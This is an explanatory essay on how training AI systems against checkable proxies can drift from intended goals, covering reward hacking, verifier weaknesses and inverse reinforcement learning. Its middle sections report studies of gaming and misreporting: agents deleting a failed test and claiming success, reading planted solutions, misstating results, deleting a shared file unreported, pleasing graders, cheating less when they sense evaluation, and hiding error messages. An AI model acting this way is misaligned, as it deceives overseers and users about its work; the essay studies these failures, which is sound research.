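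### Useful substitutes and harmful ones

Manski observes that many researchers still consider empirical work useful only if it studies quantities that the data and assumptions identify exactly. He rarely finds them giving an explicit reason, other than wanting to improve "understanding". He blames incentives, since scientific communities reward strong, novel findings and the public rewards simple answers. As in the multitask model, effort then goes to whatever earns the reward. He counters with the statistician John Tukey's view that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one.

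The history suggests that an exact answer to a different question can also be useful, but it helps a great deal if researchers say that they changed the question. Readers of *Moving the Goalposts* can see which people are missing and look for evidence about them. Someone who reads only "the effect of service on earnings is −$2,000" has no reason to look for such evidence, because that sentence doesn't mention that anyone is missing.

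Announcing the change isn't enough. Cardiologists knew that they were measuring extra heartbeats rather than deaths, but they hadn't tested whether drugs that prevented the extra beats also prevented deaths. They had evidence that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer, but this didn't show that using drugs to reduce the beats would help. The clinic's approval ratings have the same weakness. Comparing A and B only among the patients the clinic reached would be more like trimming, since it would at least measure health.

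Checking the real outcome later can limit the damage from a bad substitute, but only if somebody does it and acts on the result. Both happened with the arrhythmia trial. US accelerated approval is supposed to work similarly. Companies may sell a drug on the strength of a surrogate if they go on to confirm its benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, but regulators had converted 29 to regular approval, so in some cases the confirming evidence was another surrogate.

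## Do AI systems trained on checkable goals drift from what was intended?

Drug regulators find out whether a surrogate measure was misleading by waiting to see which patients do better. A similar check is much faster for software, because a program's maintainers can read an AI-written change that passed the tests and decide whether they would accept it.

Drift occurs when training on a check moves a system away from the intended goal. To detect it, researchers have to measure performance on both the check and the intended goal, and compare systems that have had more and less of the training. Poor code that passes its tests is not in itself evidence of drift, because the model might have written even worse code before its training.

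### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified gives an AI a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its answer. In research published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of those changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

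Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

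The correction is sensible but rough. With only 47 human changes, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which the researchers left out of their confidence intervals. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the AI look worse by comparison. But the researchers asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

The researchers warn against treating the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The models are also old by now. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025.

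The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is large, but these data show little sign that changes got worse as test scores rose. Later models passed more tests, and maintainers also accepted more of their changes. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so it could easily be zero.

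More recent evidence comes from everyday use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The 2% figure can't be compared with the maintainers' verdicts, because Zhang counted only severe misconduct, and an honest agent can still write code that maintainers don't want.

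Cheating is possible much more often than that. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models, told to look for shortcuts, passed 22% of 1,860 tasks without solving them. Models also take shortcuts when nobody suggests it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles. They passed 41.5% on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, which included finding a published solution online. If a developer had used those passes as training rewards, more than a third of the rewards would have been for cheating.

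### Doing what the grader rewards

A model that cheats on a programming test may have learned one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Or it may have learned to work out what its grader will reward and do that, which could affect its behaviour on any task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this broader tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

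In one reported example, a user asked a model late in its training for a random odd number. Apparently stray data next to the request indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should therefore give an even number, and answered 4.

Models don't always write down such reasoning, and they may distrust claims they are shown. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote fake news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented a claim as true, then trained a model further on them.

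Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts using them. It might be trying to please the grader. But it might have concluded that users like comprehensions too, or simply have them on its mind after reading so much about them. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. In one set of documents the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops, and in the other set the preferences are swapped. They then measured

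grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points. A model that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −100, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and an invented EU regulation.

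They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When they set two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, against each other, the gap stayed small and fairly flat, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

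The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more late in training than early on. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

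To test the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to hack its rewards. On comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 for the hacking version. (If the two copies mirror each other, a gap of 86 means using comprehensions 93% of the time in one and 7% in the other.) The gap changed much less for a second model that had learned to hack less thoroughly.

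The rise from 33 to 86 supports the method, but it can't show what ordinary training does, because Redwood set out to produce a model that hacks. The evidence about ordinary training comes from a single run of o3, a 2025 model, examined before the safety training that a public model would get. A model with more reinforcement learning may also simply absorb documents about graders more readily. Still, of the work on AI systems described here, this study comes closest to showing drift in a leading company's own training, because it follows one system over time.

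Reward-seeking does no harm while the grader rewards the right thing. A reward-seeking adviser would try to make patients healthy if the clinic graded it on health, but would tell them whatever it expected them to like if the clinic graded it on approval. Good behaviour in a test would not show whether the adviser was seeking reward or cared about the patients.

### Weakening a perfect verifier

Researchers studying what a faulty verifier does to a model would ideally train the model on that verifier while scoring it with a perfect one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) did this with a task small enough to solve completely. In the task, a program decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, using ten features such as the tool involved, the agent's role and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can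 work out exactly which features settle each decision. The trained model had to explain decisions by naming those features.

The true score combines *precision*, the share of the named features that really mattered, with *recall*, the share of the deciding features that the model named:

true score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Answers also lose points for being long and for naming the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and the model names those three and five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the score is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision would give this answer full marks.

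Arunkumar and colleagues weakened the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a small language model with each version. The model started with a true score of 0.73. Where they did two runs, the table gives both results.

| Verifier used in training | What is wrong with it | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
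| Language model as judge | May misread the explanation | 0.87 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Random errors, 5% of features | Misreads which features the model named | 0.82 |
| Random errors, 15% | Same | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors, 30% | Same | 0.64 |
| Decision only | Ignores the explanation | 0.71 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only if the features settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

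After training with the sufficiency verifier, the explanations were worse than before, even though the verifier's score for them on new cases reached 0.94. The model had learned to name almost every feature, averaging 7.5 by the end of one run and 8.6 by the end of the other. It did the same with the recall-only verifier.

The decision-only verifier, the most common kind in mathematics and programming, failed differently. Almost every answer named the right decision, so nearly all received the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

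The harm depended mainly on how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, which Arunkumar and colleagues call its *selection error*. They could measure this before any training. A missing rule could change as many as 10% of all decisions, but it rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, so it did little harm. The sufficiency verifier preferred the worse explanation in 21% of comparisons. They fitted a simple formula to their first set of runs:

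loss of true score ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with something to learn

Verifiers that overrate explanations did more harm than those that underrate them, just as false accepts did more harm than false rejects. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate, so a selection error of 0.10 would lead to a loss of about 0.18 and 0.08, respectively.

Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the work with different software and a second small model. The order held, but the constants fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. In ten runs with the sufficiency verifier, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. They measured each loss against a model trained with the exact verifier, so in some of these runs the model may have improved less than that one rather than got worse than when it started.

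A more capable starting model may be better at exploiting a verifier. Extra preparation raised the second model's starting score from 0.67 to 0.76, and the loss from the sufficiency verifier then grew from 0.02 to 0.09. The problem could be worse in larger models, but no model in these experiments had more than about four billion parameters, and several of the weakened verifiers had only one run each.

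On real access rules it had never seen, the hacked model still named nearly every feature, yet it got the highest true score of any version, because naming too many features lowers precision only slightly on real rules. The true score was itself a proxy for a useful explanation, and it happened to track that goal well only on the artificial rules.

Evidence on larger models is less controlled. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from four companies and found that they cheated at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (a model in DeepSeek's R1 series). It also compared two DeepSeek models with a common origin, and the one whose training relied on reinforcement learning cheated considerably more on the same tasks. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

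### The newest models and the tests they pass

Several of the newest models are among those that cheat least, which suggests that training on checkable goals does not always make models cheat more. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

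Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

So highly capable models can have low cheating rates, and a developer can train on checkable goals without producing an agent that cheats half the time. But recent models don't all have low rates. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, from a few days later, cheated in 8.0%.

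Cheating rates also vary greatly between tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that on a different set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one task with a tempting shortcut, peralice then added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

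Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. At first peralice believed the model and assumed the graders had made a mistake. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The added line may also have made it clearer that shortcuts were against the rules. But if the newest models behave better when they think someone is testing them, a low cheating rate on a test they recognise will understate how often they cheat elsewhere.

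Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid having to judge whether an agent cheated. They took 89 programming tasks and added a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests, with software that records every time an agent opens them. They then gave five agents the tasks under five sets of instructions, which made 2,225 runs:

| Model | No warning | Avoid possible hacks | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the folder |
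|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and a precise one almost eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after a general warning, and in one run its reasoning ended up treating the planted solution as legitimate help. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since a developer who knew the exact weakness would fix it. Kouremetis also found that instructions reduce cheating. The strictest ones cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but shifted some of the cheating from web searches, which are easy to notice, to probing the test equipment.

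Roth and colleagues' cheating rates are lower bounds, because the study counts an agent that cheats without opening the planted files as honest. For Claude Opus 5 with a general warning, the true rate is between 17.4% and 100%. If a later model opened the files in only 2% of runs, its true rate would be between 2% and 100%, and it could still cheat more than Opus 5 by other means. A fall in detected cheating therefore shows that total cheating fell only under a further assumption, such as that undetected cheating has not grown.

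That assumption looks doubtful as a general rule, because models rank differently on different kinds of cheating. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other evaluations. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in the one where a task's tests contradict its instructions, and on at most 2% in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least when tests contradicted the instructions.

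### Breaking a rule or misreading it

Whether opening those files is cheating depends partly on what the agent could be expected to understand. A note in the folder says the files are for validating the benchmark. Roth and colleagues treat this as a sign to stay out, but the note doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, mentioned this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. This counts as a hack in the table, although a system trying to deceive its user would hardly have reported it.

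Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, used chess to study this ambiguity. In an earlier experiment, a researcher had told OpenAI's Astra model that the aim was to measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs, and had left a chess engine where the model could find it. Hoang repeated the experiment 20 times. Astra used the engine every time, won 19 games and drew the other, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

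Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition, which described working things out through one's own knowledge and reasoning but did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read the definition, did not use the engine in any of the five games, and lost them all. Five games is a very small sample, since a model that used the engine in 40% of games would still avoid it in five straight games about 8% of the time. But three much shorter definitions also led to no engine use in ten games each. Asking about "your own reasoning", with no definition, reduced engine use to one game in ten.

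Astra was probably not determined to win at any cost, because it accepted almost certain defeat once the instructions were clear. Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one. That seems right about motive, but Astra's silence about the engine is harder to excuse, though nobody had asked it to explain how it played.

Brendan Long, a reader, replied to Hoang that an AI needing such exact wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try 41 versions of the instructions and see which worked, but someone using an AI for real work needs to know in advance that it will do what they mean. Long's point matters more for the intended goal, because if a system follows the wording of a task whenever that scores better than following its obvious purpose, people won't get what they wanted, whether or not anyone would call the system dishonest.

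In one example, Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of a folder. The model had already run the files there when it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but perhaps not running them.

### When the verifier is almost perfect

Mathematics is the strongest case against the idea that checkable goals lead AI systems astray. If people state a problem correctly and a good proof checker accepts a system's proof, the system has solved the problem, whatever its goal was.

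The weak point is the formal statement of the problem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone translating this for Lean, a widely used proof checker, might write "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a system asked to prove or disprove it can disprove it in one line.

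A translator can also introduce contradictory assumptions, such as a triangle with sides of 1, 2 and 5, which can't exist. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof of any claim about this triangle. The audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found benchmark statements that were trivially true, which is a failure of the same general kind.

Even a few faulty problems can account for a large share of a system's successes when the other problems are hard. Suppose a developer trains a system to prove 10,000 formal statements, 100 of which contain a mistake that makes them trivial to prove. If the system proves those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, the checker accepts 595 proofs and training rewards them all equally, though 17% are worthless. If the correct statements are harder and the system proves only 1% of them, just over half of the accepted proofs are worthless.

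The danger is greater when the same system both translates a problem and proves it. An extra assumption usually makes a proof easier, so if the reward depends only on whether the proof passes the checker, training will favour translations that add assumptions. The sufficiency verifier similarly favoured explanations that named every feature.

Checking that a goal matches what was intended is easier in mathematics than in most fields, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. When a system announces a proof of a famous conjecture, experts can read the statement and the definitions it uses. Nobody can do that for millions of machine-translated training problems, so translation mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed there than in the proof of a famous conjecture.

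### Solving problems and understanding them

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not be what mathematicians most want. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They think AI companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

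Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because the person who found the proof normally understood it and could explain the new ideas to others. When a machine finds the proof, the checker can accept it before anyone understands it. Solving problems may then become a weaker proxy for understanding, as average speed became a weaker proxy for short journeys in the traffic simulation.

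However, a proof that nobody understands yet does not remove any understanding that people already had. Mathematicians can study it, simplify it and look for ideas to use elsewhere, so solving a problem is likely to add some understanding. Some people need only the answer. A programmer who wants to know whether an algorithm always gives the right result can rely on a verified proof without reading it.

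The companies' approach would cause active damage, rather than just miss an opportunity, only if it used up something that understanding depends on. For example, young mathematicians might avoid a subject if they expect a machine to solve its main problems first, or universities might hire fewer people to explain and connect results. These worries are plausible, but we can't tell from a count of solved problems whether they are justified, because the count would look equally impressive whether understanding was growing or shrinking.

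This dispute is mostly about what companies choose to pursue. A system has not drifted if it proves the theorems its developers give it and those theorems are stated correctly. If they are the wrong theorems to care about, the developers moved away from the intended goal before training began.

Tests for cheating can't detect that kind of change. An adviser that the clinic trained on approval ratings could earn high ratings honestly and have a perfect record on Gray Swan's test, no matter how many of its patients stayed ill.

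Developers don't necessarily neglect what a benchmark leaves out. Maintainers who reviewed AI-written code found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. Presumably Anthropic either trained for code quality in some other way or improved it as a by-product of other training.

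## Can the intended goal be learned from behaviour or feedback?

A developer who can't measure the intended goal and doesn't want to use a proxy might try to have the AI learn the goal from people's choices. Doctors reveal something about what they want when they choose a treatment, and so do raters when they prefer one answer to another. If the AI could infer the goal from these choices, nobody would have to write it down or find a test for it. But even an unlimited number of such choices can fit several different goals.

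### Different goals, same choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer someone's goal from what they do. It describes the goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step a person or system takes. One obvious source of ambiguity is the reward function that gives every step zero. It makes every choice equally good, so it fits anything a perfect decision maker might do.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which differences between reward functions no amount of data could reveal. Earlier researchers had usually added assumptions until only one reward function fit the data. Following Manski, Skalse and colleagues instead describe all the reward functions that fit, then ask whether the differences between them matter.

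Often they don't. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient now, for a reward of 10, or run a test now and treat at the next visit, for a reward of 12. The doctor values a reward at the next visit at 0.9 times the same reward today, so testing first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the doctor tests. A much stranger reward function adds 90 for running the test and subtracts 100 from the treatment that follows. Testing first is then worth

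90 + 0.9 × (12 − 100) = 10.8

which is the same as before. Nobody could tell these reward functions apart by watching the doctor. But the difference is harmless here, because a system that learned the strange one would also test first.

A common model of human choice assumes that people usually pick better options but sometimes make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model, unlimited observation of how a person acts in one environment leaves the person's rewards ambiguous in two ways. Reward can move between earlier and later steps, as in the doctor's case, or between the possible results of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Neither change affects which policy is best in that environment.

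### When the environment changes

The strange reward function causes trouble if the system values the future differently from the doctor. Suppose the system uses a discount factor of 0.95 instead of the doctor's 0.9. Testing first is actually worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which is still more than the 10 for treating now. But the strange reward function values testing first at 90 + 0.95 × (12 − 100) = 6.4, so the system would skip the test.

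A change in how actions work can do the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a robot on a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work similarly. These rewards fit their example:

| How the robot actually moves | Plain reward | Odd reward |
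|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns 1 on average with either reward, since (−1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1. The robot therefore behaves the same way with both. On a dry floor, where it always moves in the direction it tries to go, the odd reward would send it left.

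Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change is. For any observed behaviour, there are two reward functions that both fit it but disagree as much as possible in the new environment. This is a worst case, and a learning method that favours simple rewards might never pick the wrong one. Developers can also exclude such rewards by assumption, but that helps only if the true reward satisfies the assumption.

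Collecting better data is a safer remedy. Watching the robot on both floors would be enough to tell the two rewards apart. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each source resolves something the other doesn't. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most popular sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

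People who make mistakes can reveal more about what they value than people who don't. Someone who always picks the better of two outcomes reveals which one they prefer, but not by how much. That isn't enough to decide whether a patient should give up a guaranteed partial recovery for a 50% chance of a full one. If people err more often when two outcomes are close in value, the error rate shows how far apart in value the outcomes are. But this works only if mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

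### Goals and mistakes

Real people's mistakes are more systematic than that. They often overvalue immediate rewards, for example, and many dislike risk. Skalse and Abate calculate how much error the usual model of choice can tolerate. The model can still find the best policy if people take the best action more often than any other and every action sometimes. To rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy people's choices are. An error about how people value the future can stop it from finding even the best policy.

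An obvious response is to learn people's mistakes from data along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why data alone can't do this. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. These three explanations, for example, fit anybody:

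| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and does what the person does | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each predicts every action perfectly, so watching the person in more environments can't rule any of them out.

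Scientists usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that explains a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the absurd explanations add only a few lines to that minimum, so simplicity gives little reason to reject them. Simplicity also can't distinguish a correct explanation from one in which the person wants the exact opposite and systematically fails to get it, because converting one into the other takes only two changes of sign.

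They also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates goals from errors has to specify how strong the effect is in each case. The claim about length is a conjecture, and program length also depends on the programming language, but the mirror-image explanation is a problem in any ordinary language.

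The result still leaves some hope. People often agree about each other's motives, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few weak ones will be enough. Researchers have tried to supply such assumptions by building known biases into their models of human behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the biases and the reward in separate steps, and had serious practical difficulties.

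But weak assumptions may exclude only the absurd cases. Suppose a patient keeps missing appointments. If we assume that people mostly pursue what they want, we can rule out a secret wish to be ill, but we can't tell whether the patient finds the appointments useless or values them and forgets. An AI that serves the patient well would stop sending reminders in the first case and send more in the second.

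### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Instead of watching people act, most developers ask them to compare a system's outputs. This avoids some of the difficulty, but the evaluators have to know what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when they see only part of it. Evaluators then judge what they think happened, so training rewards apparent value:

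apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. Installing the drivers for a graphics card is worth 1, and then installing CUDA, which lets programs use the card for calculations, is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log reports only the drivers, the assistant either didn't try to install CUDA or failed and hid the errors.

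In the easy case, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In the hard case, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| What the assistant does | Easy case: true value | Easy case: apparent value | Hard case: true value | Hard case: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
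| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easy case, the best policy is to try installing CUDA and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the evaluator. When CUDA installs, the total is 11. When it fails and the error is hidden, the true total is −5, but the evaluator averages this with the 1 for stopping early and gets −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, the average of 11 and −2. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the system looks better than the best policy and evaluators overestimate it more. Logging errors looks better only if the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden error above 83%.

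In the hard case, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that it would rate a visible attempt to install CUDA higher, even though the attempt will probably fail. This is *overjustification*, in which a system gives up true value so that evaluators underestimate its performance less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting proving to a supervisor that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

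They prove that if what happened fully determines what evaluators see, and training finds a policy that looks best but isn't, at least one of these failures must occur. This policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so by the formula, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that always finds the highest apparent value. But it also assumes that evaluators are more consistent than real people, so real feedback could be worse. Like the person reading the log, the clinic's raters see only part of what happens. They see the conversation but not what happens over the following year, and they may not notice that the advice left out a serious risk.

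### Allowing for what evaluators believe

If developers knew how suspicious an evaluator was, they could correct for it. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training chose the wrong policy. When they built the evaluator's beliefs into the learning method, the method found the best policy in three of the four cases.

In the remaining case, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If the evaluator considers both possibilities equally likely, the choices determine only the average of their values, which is 11. The evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 1 with honest logging and 21 with hidden errors, and a system that learned those values would hide its errors. Sometimes a reward function that fits all the feedback leads to worse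 results than ordinary training. Where the feedback determines the values, the developers still need a good estimate of what each evaluator believes, although small mistakes in that estimate cause only small errors.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers evaluators with mistaken beliefs about what will happen next. Suppose an evaluator wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid as quickly as possible, but wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The evaluator therefore prefers a short path to the left edge over a longer one towards the treasure. A system that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the evaluator knows this too, would conclude that the evaluator wants something on the left.

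Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by scoring each path in two parts:

score = reward along the path + the future reward the evaluator expects from where it ends

The method learns both parts from the evaluator's choices. It can then treat the attraction of the left edge as a belief and discard it, keeping only the wish to reach the treasure quickly. This provably recovers the evaluator's preferences if the evaluator ranks paths by how they expect each one to continue, and expects the effect of a path's endpoint to fade over time.

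This could help the clinic when a rater prefers advice to take antibiotics for a cold because they believe antibiotics cure colds. The system should learn that the rater wants patients to recover, not that antibiotics are good in themselves. But the method assumes that evaluators see every step of the paths they compare, so it doesn't help when error messages are hidden or a risk is omitted.

### Predicting an AI from its own behaviour

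The same problem arises when people try to infer an AI's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an AI's behaviour in one environment reveals about what it will do in another. Their assumptions strongly favour the observer. They assume that the AI is competent, so it always takes the decision with the best expected result according to its internal model of the world. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, which means that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the AI was observed. Finally, they assume that observers know which result the AI is trying to improve, and that this result is scored from 0 to 1.

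In their medical example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called a tablet and an injection. The AI has learned exactly how often each works, both for patients with good blood pressure and for the rest. Now a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

| | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|
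| Good blood pressure, well | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, ill | 20% | 0% |
| Other blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| Success the AI might expect with the second drug | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The last row uses the calculation for the clinic's missing patients. For the 40% whose blood pressure was already good, the second drug changes nothing. For the other 60%, the data don't show what would happen if a drug changed their blood pressure, and the AI's model could contain any answer.

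Observers can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below the other treatment's lowest. They can rule out neither here, because the injection's success rate could be between 40% and 100% and the tablet's between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the data. In one, the AI expects success rates of 80% for the injection and 20% for the tablet, so it would choose the injection. In the other, it expects 40% for the injection and 80% for the tablet, so it would choose the tablet.

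More patients from the same population wouldn't help, but a different population could. Suppose the treatments worked as well as before for patients with good blood pressure, but these patients made up 90% of the population. The tablet's range would be 0.45 to 0.55 and the injection's 0.90 to 1.0, so observers could be sure the AI wouldn't choose the tablet. In this example, they can be sure only if the share of patients with good blood pressure is above two thirds. Observing a grounded AI in more environments can also narrow the ranges and never widens them.

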